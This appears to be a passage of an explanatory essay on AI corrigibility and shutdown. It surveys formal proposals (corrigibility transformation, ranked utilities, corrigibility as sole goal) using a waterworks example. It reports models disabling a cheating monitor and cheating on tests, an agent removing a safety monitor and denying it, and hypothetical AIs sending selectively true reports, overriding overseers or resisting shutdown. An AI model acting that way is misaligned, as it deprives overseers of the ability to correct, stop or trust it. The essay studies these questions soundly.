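| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on and refuses to stop | 100 | 100 |
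| Carries on and stops if told to | 50 | 100.1 |
| Disables the button and would refuse to stop | 99 | 99 |
| Disables the button but would stop if told to | 99 | 99.1 |

The AI now does best by carrying on unless Ines orders it to stop. It cares only about its immediate reward, which it gets before she can press the button. That reward includes full credit for the 100 units it is certain the plan would gain, so her decision doesn't reduce it, whether or not she is right.

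Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the AI performs as well as before until someone requests a correction (Theorem 3.1). He assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the AI has. The method discourages interference with corrections only if interfering has some disadvantage for the AI, so Hudson advises designers to make sure there is at least a slight one.

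Hudson tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1 per cent.

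The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. The transformed goal made them accept being stopped but did not prevent the behaviour that made stopping them necessary. Hudson suggests that training a model on the transformed goal would be more reliable than describing it in a prompt, but has not yet tested this on language models.

This approach still depends on judgment about what counts as an instruction. The AI accepts corrections only through designated channels. In one of Hudson's grid worlds, the AI was meant to accept shutdown signals from the designated channel and disable the other channel. If the stop button is the only designated channel and Ines phones instead, the AI has no special reason to listen. If the designers broaden the channel to include any genuine instruction from her, the AI has to judge which instructions are genuine.

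### Deference that outranks the task

An AI could also want to obey more than it wants anything else. In a December 2025 paper on incomplete preferences and shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues show why an ordinary reward for obedience isn't enough. If the AI adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh any reward. For example, a reward of 1,000 won't stop an AI that would gain 1,001 by disobeying.

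One proposal is to give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. "Azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow. In the same way, no gain on the task can make up for disobeying an order to stop. This requires non-Archimedean utilities, in which one value can be infinitely larger than another. The AI must also prefer to stop when told to stop and to carry on when told to carry on.

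The paper argues that safety requires uncertainty, an allowance for people's incomplete preferences, and ranked utilities together. (Thornley's proposal concerns gaps in the AI's own preferences.) As in the off-switch game, the first two affect deference only through the AI's estimate of how much it has to learn from people, so only the ranking would make a fully informed AI obey someone it knew to be wrong.

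Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, achieves a similar ranking with ordinary numbers by limiting how much a task can be worth. The AI multiplies each of five scores by a weight and adds up the results:

- **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting or switching off without it.
- **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
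- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** a penalty of up to 1 for actions that change what it will be possible to do later.
- **Task:** the value of the work itself, which must lie between −B and B.

If *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the weights in that order, and *c* is the smallest penalty for an irreversible action, the weights must get smaller down the list and satisfy:

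*w*₁ > *w*₃ + ½*w*₄ + B*w*₅

*w*₃ > ½*w*₄ + B*w*₅

*w*₄ > 2B*w*₅ / *c*

Suppose B is 100, *c* is 1, and the weights are 1,000, 600, 500, 400 and 1. If Ines's AI overrides her, it gains 100 points for the task and loses 2,000 for deference, so it waits. If a task could be worth 5,000, the AI would override her. The limit on task value is therefore essential, even though it means the AI can't distinguish a very good result from an even better one.

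Nayebi proves that the AI will always wait, no matter what the human can see or how often she makes mistakes (Theorem 1). Maya's AI ran legacy code without asking because her answers about it were always wrong, whereas Nayebi's AI would ask every time. If Maya and the AI couldn't exchange messages, always asking would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

The AI doesn't have to learn its scores perfectly. With the weights above, suppose its estimate of the total is never wrong by more than 0.1 and it always picks the option it scores highest. The chance that it acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is then at most 0.4 per cent. If its estimate can be wrong by 10, that limit rises to 40 per cent. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI that someone has tampered with will ever break these rules, though a procedure can check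 a limited number of steps.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down is safe and that the human stops the AI whenever her evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutting down. Ines's competence therefore still affects whether she benefits, even though it doesn't affect whether the AI defers to her.

### Correction as the only goal

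Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks combining corrigibility with other goals is a mistake because those goals give an AI reasons to resist being changed. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose only goal is to empower a particular person, its principal, to understand, guide and correct it. If the principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure she could change or cancel the instruction at any time.

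Such an AI does ordinary work because giving it commands is one way the principal controls it. If she asks for pictures of cats and it doesn't draw them, she has less power over what it does. If Ines were the principal, the waterworks AI could tell her it was certain her order would lose 100 units, but it would stop if she still wanted it to. The 100 units would matter to it only because they might matter to her.

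Potham and Harms offer a research plan rather than a proof. They hope that corrigibility is a simple enough goal to train, and that a nearly corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining faults. Harms said in an interview with Wilbin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially no experimental work had followed. Harms has also withdrawn a proposed mathematical definition of the goal after realising that an AI could score well on it by ruining the world.

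The most obvious danger is misuse. In one of the paper's examples, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms class this refusal as a failure of corrigibility. To prevent misuse, they suggest certifying principals, auditing what they do, and setting technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would protect the public, but they would also prevent the principal from fully correcting the AI.

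The AI also has to judge for itself what keeps the principal in control. In another example, it finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door because the principal can easily reopen it but can't restore spoiled food, and then it tells her what it did.

It is harder to say what the AI should do if Ines orders it to remove its stop button because the button keeps sticking. Obeying would weaken her control over the AI, but so would ignoring her order. A more competent AI might make a better decision, and unlike an AI that defers out of humility, it wouldn't lose its reason to care about her control as its competence grew. But if it misunderstood what control meant to her, it could override her while trying to protect her power.

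### Whether the problem requires a special design

Thorstad doubts that accepting shutdown is as unnatural for an AI as these proposals suggest. Thornley's theorems assume that an agent doesn't care about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An AI that cared about respecting people's requests would not fit this assumption.

Thorstad also disputes some of the requirements, including one shared by Soares and Thornley, that the AI never try to cause its own shutdown. If an AI realises that it is about to cause a catastrophe, people would presumably be glad for it to ask them to shut it down. He thinks the important question is whether an AI would resist shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic, and that existing arguments need further assumptions to show that it would.

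One of those arguments, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have made it behave well in training. Thorstad compares this to assuming that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake, because she has never come across one. His objection is reasonable, because modern AI systems do apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly.

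Such respect doesn't depend on humility, but it lets the AI decide what respect requires. Like an AI that treats its overseer as a guru, Ines's AI might carry on because it thought she would have agreed to that if she had known about the 100 units. An AI that ranked her actual order above everything else would stop.

### When interfering is useful

So far, the AI has always lost something by interfering with the button. Suppose the AI can send Ines a progress report. Everything in the report is true, but it leaves out the facts that would worry her, so she becomes much less likely to press the button. It is also quicker to write than a full report, so the AI gains 1 unit.

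| Design | Disabling the button loses 1 | The selective report gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special design | Disables it | Sends it |
| Utility indifference | Leaves it alone | Sends it |
| No preference about length | Leaves it alone | Sends it |
| Corrigibility transformation | Leaves it alone | Sends it |
| Ranked utilities | Leaves it alone | Sends it, unless the caution penalty applies |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Leaves it alone | Sends a full report, if it recognises the problem |

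An AI with no preference about length now gets 11 if it stops early and 111 if it finishes, compared with 10 and 110 before. It sends the report because doing so is better at either length, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. The same is true of the AI with a transformed goal. Hudson accepts that an AI may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and suggests adding incentives for caution.

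Nayebi's AI has a stronger motive to persuade Ines, because it won't act without her approval and gains the full 100 if she approves. The truthfulness score doesn't prevent this, because every statement in the report is true. Nayebi replies that the caution score blocks true but misleading statements if they would lead to something irreversible. That would protect Ines from a plan that permanently damaged the pumps, but not necessarily from one she could later undo.

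As an AI becomes more competent, it will probably find more ways to influence its overseers that sacrifice nothing or help with its work. It could then become less likely to receive an order to stop, even if its reason for accepting one remained as strong as ever. Harms's proposal addresses this most directly, because it gives the AI a reason to tell Ines whatever she needs to know to correct it. But the AI would have to judge what she needs to know, and Ines couldn't check its judgment without finding out what it had left out.

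## Deference owed because people cannot verify the AI or have the right to decide

The AI could have a reason to defer to Ines because she can't check its judgment, even if it correctly believes that it knows more about pumps than she does. It could also defer because the people of the town have the right to make decisions about the town's water, whoever understands water best. Neither reason requires Ines to be the better judge, so both could still apply when humility no longer gives the AI a reason to defer.

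### Sound and flawed AIs that look alike

Suppose 1,000 waterworks use the same kind of AI as Ines. In 900 of them the AI is sound, and in the other 100 training has left a subtle flaw in its goals. All 1,000 AIs are equally confident, and nobody can tell them apart. When a sound AI overrides its overseer, its town gains 10. When a flawed one does, its town loses 200. If every AI overrode its overseer when it thought it knew better, the average result would be:

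0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

If every AI deferred, the result would be 0. Deferring is the better policy, even though nine out of ten AIs would do good by overriding.

Growing competence doesn't weaken this argument if it makes flawed AIs more dangerous in the same proportion as it makes sound ones more useful. For example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 2,000, overriding is worth −110. The argument fails if the gain from a sound AI rises above about 22 while the loss stays at 200, or if fewer than one AI in 21 is flawed.

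OpenAI accepts the main premise. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

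In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a related reason for wanting AI to accept correction. He thinks a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to shape the future without correction, may be much harder to build than an AI that safely follows instructions. A sovereign AI's goals would have to be almost exactly right, because a powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong goals could destroy nearly everything people value. An AI that follows instructions can be safe even with quite strange motives, as long as it turns down the opportunities to seize power that it actually gets.

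### Evidence that only the AI has

If flawed AIs are as confident as sound ones, an AI's confidence is no evidence that it is sound. Ines's AI should be only 90 per cent sure that it is sound, and it would need to be more than about 95 per cent sure for overriding her to be worthwhile. So far this is still a kind of humility, although the AI is unsure about itself and not about what people want.

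Now suppose the AI inspects its own code and training records in a way that Ines can't follow. Sound AIs always pass this inspection, and one flawed AI in ten passes too. If Ines's AI passes, the probability that it is sound rises to:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.989

Overriding her is now worth about 7.7 on average, so the AI has a reason to stop deferring.

Ines sees only the AI's report of the inspection. If flawed AIs would also claim to have passed, the report gives her no evidence that this AI did. If overseers gave way to every AI that claimed to have passed, all 1,000 would override them and the average would be −11 again. Given what she knows, Ines is right to insist on deference, even though the AI is right that overriding her would probably help the town.

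(The AI's evidence is only as good as its inspection. A flaw in its goals might come with a flaw in how it reads its own code. If flawed AIs always seemed to themselves to have passed, the AI should still be only 90 per cent sure.)

An airline passenger who knows she isn't carrying a bomb is in a similar position. Scanning her achieves nothing and makes her late, but she wouldn't want the airport to let other people skip the scanner because they said they were harmless. She benefits when they are scanned, so exempting herself would be unfair. A sound AI could likewise recognise a duty not to exploit trust that people cannot check.

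If sound AIs kept to this duty, any AI that overrode its overseer would have to be flawed, and people could shut it down without hesitation. But if 90 sound AIs and 10 flawed ones overrode their overseers on the same day, nine out of ten overrides would be false alarms. One more override by a sound AI would make overrides only slightly less useful as a warning, so an AI that weighed only the consequences might still override its overseer for a gain of 7.7.

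The AI therefore needs a commitment that it doesn't reconsider whenever it finds new evidence. Carlsmith describes obedience as this kind of commitment. His ideal AI checks whether an action follows its instructions and does not try to maximise how many instructions it follows over time, so it obeys an order to shut down even though it won't be able to obey anything afterwards. In practice, such a commitment is close to building deference into the AI's preferences, but the AI would also have a reason to defer that it could endorse.

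Carlsmith doesn't think such commitments should be absolute. An AI that gave infinite weight to never lying might become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it said counted as a lie. But a commitment of limited weight has the same weaknesses as an ordinary reward or penalty. A large enough gain will outweigh it, and the AI may find a harmful plan that the commitment doesn't cover, such as taking power without lying.

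### When checking works

This reason to defer should disappear once people can check an AI for themselves. Suppose an outside laboratory develops a test that sound AIs always pass, and overseers let any AI that passes override them. The table shows the average result if each sound AI produces a gain of 10.

| Share of flawed AIs that the test catches | If a flawed AI loses 200 | If a flawed AI loses 2,000 |
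|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −191 |
| 50% | −1 | −91 |
| 90% | 7 | −11 |
| 99% | 8.8 | 7 |

A test that caught just over 55 per cent of flawed AIs would be enough for the smaller risk, but the larger risk would require one that caught more than 95.5 per cent. People could therefore hand over minor decisions long before dangerous ones.

Testers have to predict what an AI will do when it has real power, because nobody can safely give it that power to find out. In Carlsmith's plan, developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it couldn't do serious damage. They then have to make sure it isn't behaving well just to mislead them, and learn enough about how its behaviour carries over to situations where it could do damage. He is fairly hopeful about the last step, because image classifiers recognise cats in unfamiliar pictures even though they don't process pictures as people do. But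 he says an AI that might destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than an image classifier.

A flawed AI may also get better at passing tests as it becomes more competent. If so, greater competence would strengthen the argument for deference based on people's inability to verify the AI, while weakening the argument based on humility.

Independent checking of this kind is still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment and the systems that monitor the models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September, instead bars the company's models from hiding their reasoning or resisting shutdown, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.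 Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code will guide the development of models from 2027.

People have to decide when a test is good enough, because otherwise a flawed AI could stop deferring by declaring that it had passed. But they may be in no hurry to decide, since an obedient AI is useful to them. An AI that deferred only until people could check it might wait indefinitely for a test that nobody was trying to develop.

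### Why knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss

Suppose a perfect test exists and Ines's AI has passed it. The town has to choose between flooding a valley for a reservoir and building a desalination plant. Even if the AI knows which would be better for the residents, it may not be entitled to choose for them.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than others doesn't give someone the right to rule them, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which these are, but he replies to the would-be expert ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Governments force people to obey, so they need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts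 are, and even well-educated experts may share biases that nobody has identified.

A perfect test would remove the worry about hidden flaws in the AI, but residents could still disagree about whether the test checked for the right values. Estlund's argument shows only that the AI's knowledge doesn't give it a right to decide. The town's right to decide needs separate support, perhaps that the residents have to live with the result and that none of them has a greater claim to decide than the others.

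OpenAI also gives reasons for human control that don't depend on people knowing better than the AI. It wants its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model should therefore help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without asking them to justify the business. OpenAI argues that "intelligence alone" cannot settle how to trade off one value against another.

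Some of OpenAI's other reasons do depend on competence. A few of its rules compensate for limits in models' intelligence, which OpenAI says is becoming less necessary. For example, it used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but they now learn to do this in training. OpenAI still expects people to need a public standard for judging models and a way to debate and change that standard. A model told only to be "helpful and safe" would decide for itself what that meant.

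OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applied the same principle to AI agents. An agent booking a trip to London might agree with the user to spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. It could not go beyond what they had agreed without asking, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. Every agreement also had to include a time at which the agent would stop until someone renewed the agreement.

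OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become smarter, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. This could give a model more room to substitute its own judgment for theirs, but the new rules forbid that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest she might regret it, but she still decides whether to send it.

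Mowshowitz also reports a new section that requires models to support correction and shutdown and to tell people when they disagree. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully meet these aims.

### Predicting a decision is not making it

An AI that defers out of humility doesn't need to consult Ines if it can predict what she will say. By the same reasoning, it could read everything the town's residents have written, predict how they would vote on the reservoir, and start building it without a vote.

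In a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Researchers have since proposed using language models to predict how each member of a group would rate a statement, and using those predictions to choose a collective statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), who recall Asimov's story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such predictions should guide people's decisions but not bind them.

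Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it. Each procedure relies on assumptions about what makes a result representative. Polling relies on the assumption that a small sample reflects the whole population. Other systems search for statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common.

| Proposal | Support in the town | Support in the valley | Overall support |
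|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Desalination plant | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A poll would favour the reservoir, but a search for common ground would favour the desalination plant. An AI could predict every figure in the table and still not know which option the town wanted, because the residents hadn't agreed how to decide. They might also change their minds after talking to each other. Deliberative polls allow for this by surveying people before and after they discuss a question.

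This is a good reason to hold the vote. It is less persuasive when the AI is predicting one person's choice and her preference is already settled. If the AI is certain that she will refuse an operation, asking her provides no new information and won't change her answer. The AI should still ask, because an operation without her consent would wrong her even if the AI had predicted her answer correctly.

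### Decisions people cannot understand

A right to decide is worth less to people who can't understand their options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer explores this through seven imaginary memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants.

In one memoir, humans may advise the ants but not act for them. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, humans may act only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

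Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom. In one case, they can do anything except alter the ants' way of life. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is and can never move to another one. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since the ants would have to be different creatures to understand the options.

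The strict limits restrict the humans to what the ants can understand, which rules out the cure. Under the Council, the ants might get the cure, but they have no real say in what happens to them. Similarly, the town's residents could keep the right to decide, and the AI could obey every decision they made, but if only the AI understood the plans, they would depend on it to tell them what they were choosing between.

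Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have a less extreme AI in mind. If people could understand any important question with enough time and help, they could still usefully take part in decisions. He doubts that people could understand everything a superintelligent AI might discover, since they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

He also thinks people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to such an AI if there are objective moral facts, because it would probably be better than people at finding them. But he asks whether people would accept its conclusion if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards. If people have a right to govern their own affairs, they could refuse even if the AI was correct.

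### Harmful orders

A right to govern your own affairs doesn't include a right to harm others. If Ines ordered the AI to cut off a neighbouring village's water, it could refuse without taking control of anything. Refusing can also be a better policy than obeying or overriding when nobody can tell which AIs are flawed. In the next table, the AI believes an order is harmful. Refusing is assumed to prevent some harm if the AI is sound and to waste time if it is flawed.

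| Policy | Sound AI (90%) | Flawed AI (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse to help and explain why | 6 | −20 | 3.4 |
| Override the overseer | 10 | −200 | −11 |

OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly told models to refuse to help with serious harm but not to enforce laws or morality, for example by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. If two of the most basic rules conflicted, they told models to do nothing by default.

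An order to stop is harder to deal with, because the only way to refuse it is to carry on. Stopping may be dangerous, as when an AI is running a city's electrical grid. If one AI in ten is flawed and would do 200 units of harm by carrying on, carrying on is the better policy when a sound AI would prevent more than about 22 units of harm by doing so. Overseers can reduce the danger by preparing a safe way to stop, such as a backup system that takes over the grid. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI asked models to plan for an abrupt shutdown before they did anything irreversible.

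### Whose orders count

The verification argument gives an AI a reason to accept correction from someone who might notice its flaws, but it doesn't establish who that should be. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, illustrates the current chain of command with a Pepsi customer service bot that follows OpenAI's rules first, then Pepsi's instructions, then the customer's. It asks what the chain of command should be once AI makes up a large part of the economy and the armed forces.

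Estlund's question applies to AI companies too. OpenAI's engineers may know more than anyone else about its models, but that doesn't make them the boss of everyone the models affect. OpenAI promised in its 2025 rules that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaves. It takes public comments on the rules, which gives the public some influence, but people from across the company approve the changes. A democratic right to decide would require more, such as laws that the company had to follow.

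An AI could try to work out who has the right to give an order. If the council voted for the desalination plant and Ines told the AI to start on the reservoir, the AI would have good reason to follow the council. But a flawed AI could use the same reasoning to conclude that nobody who wanted to stop it had the right to. It would be safer to require clear authority for orders to act, but let any of several named people order a stop. They might sometimes stop the AI unnecessarily, but that usually does less damage than wrongly ordering it to flood a valley.

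### If the AI has moral standing

All this assumes that people may switch an AI off or change its values without wronging it, which may be false if the AI has interests that matter morally. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, which doesn't mean they want to wipe out humanity. He compares obedient superintelligent AIs to servants restrained by their own motives instead of by chains and cages, and acknowledges that this raises ethical questions. Conitzer deliberately leaves open whether such an AI should have its freedom.

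The town's right to choose its water supply would not by itself entitle the town to end the life of an AI with moral standing. People's inability to check the AI might still justify some restrictions. Health officials sometimes quarantine travellers who may be carrying a dangerous disease, even though most of them turn out to be healthy. But officials must treat those travellers decently, test them promptly, and release them if they are well. People who restricted an AI with moral standing would have a similar duty to look for a reliable test and to relax the restrictions if the AI passed.

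Such an AI might also deserve a say in decisions that affect it. It would be hard to decide how much, because if each copy had a vote, anyone who could run a million copies could outvote the town.
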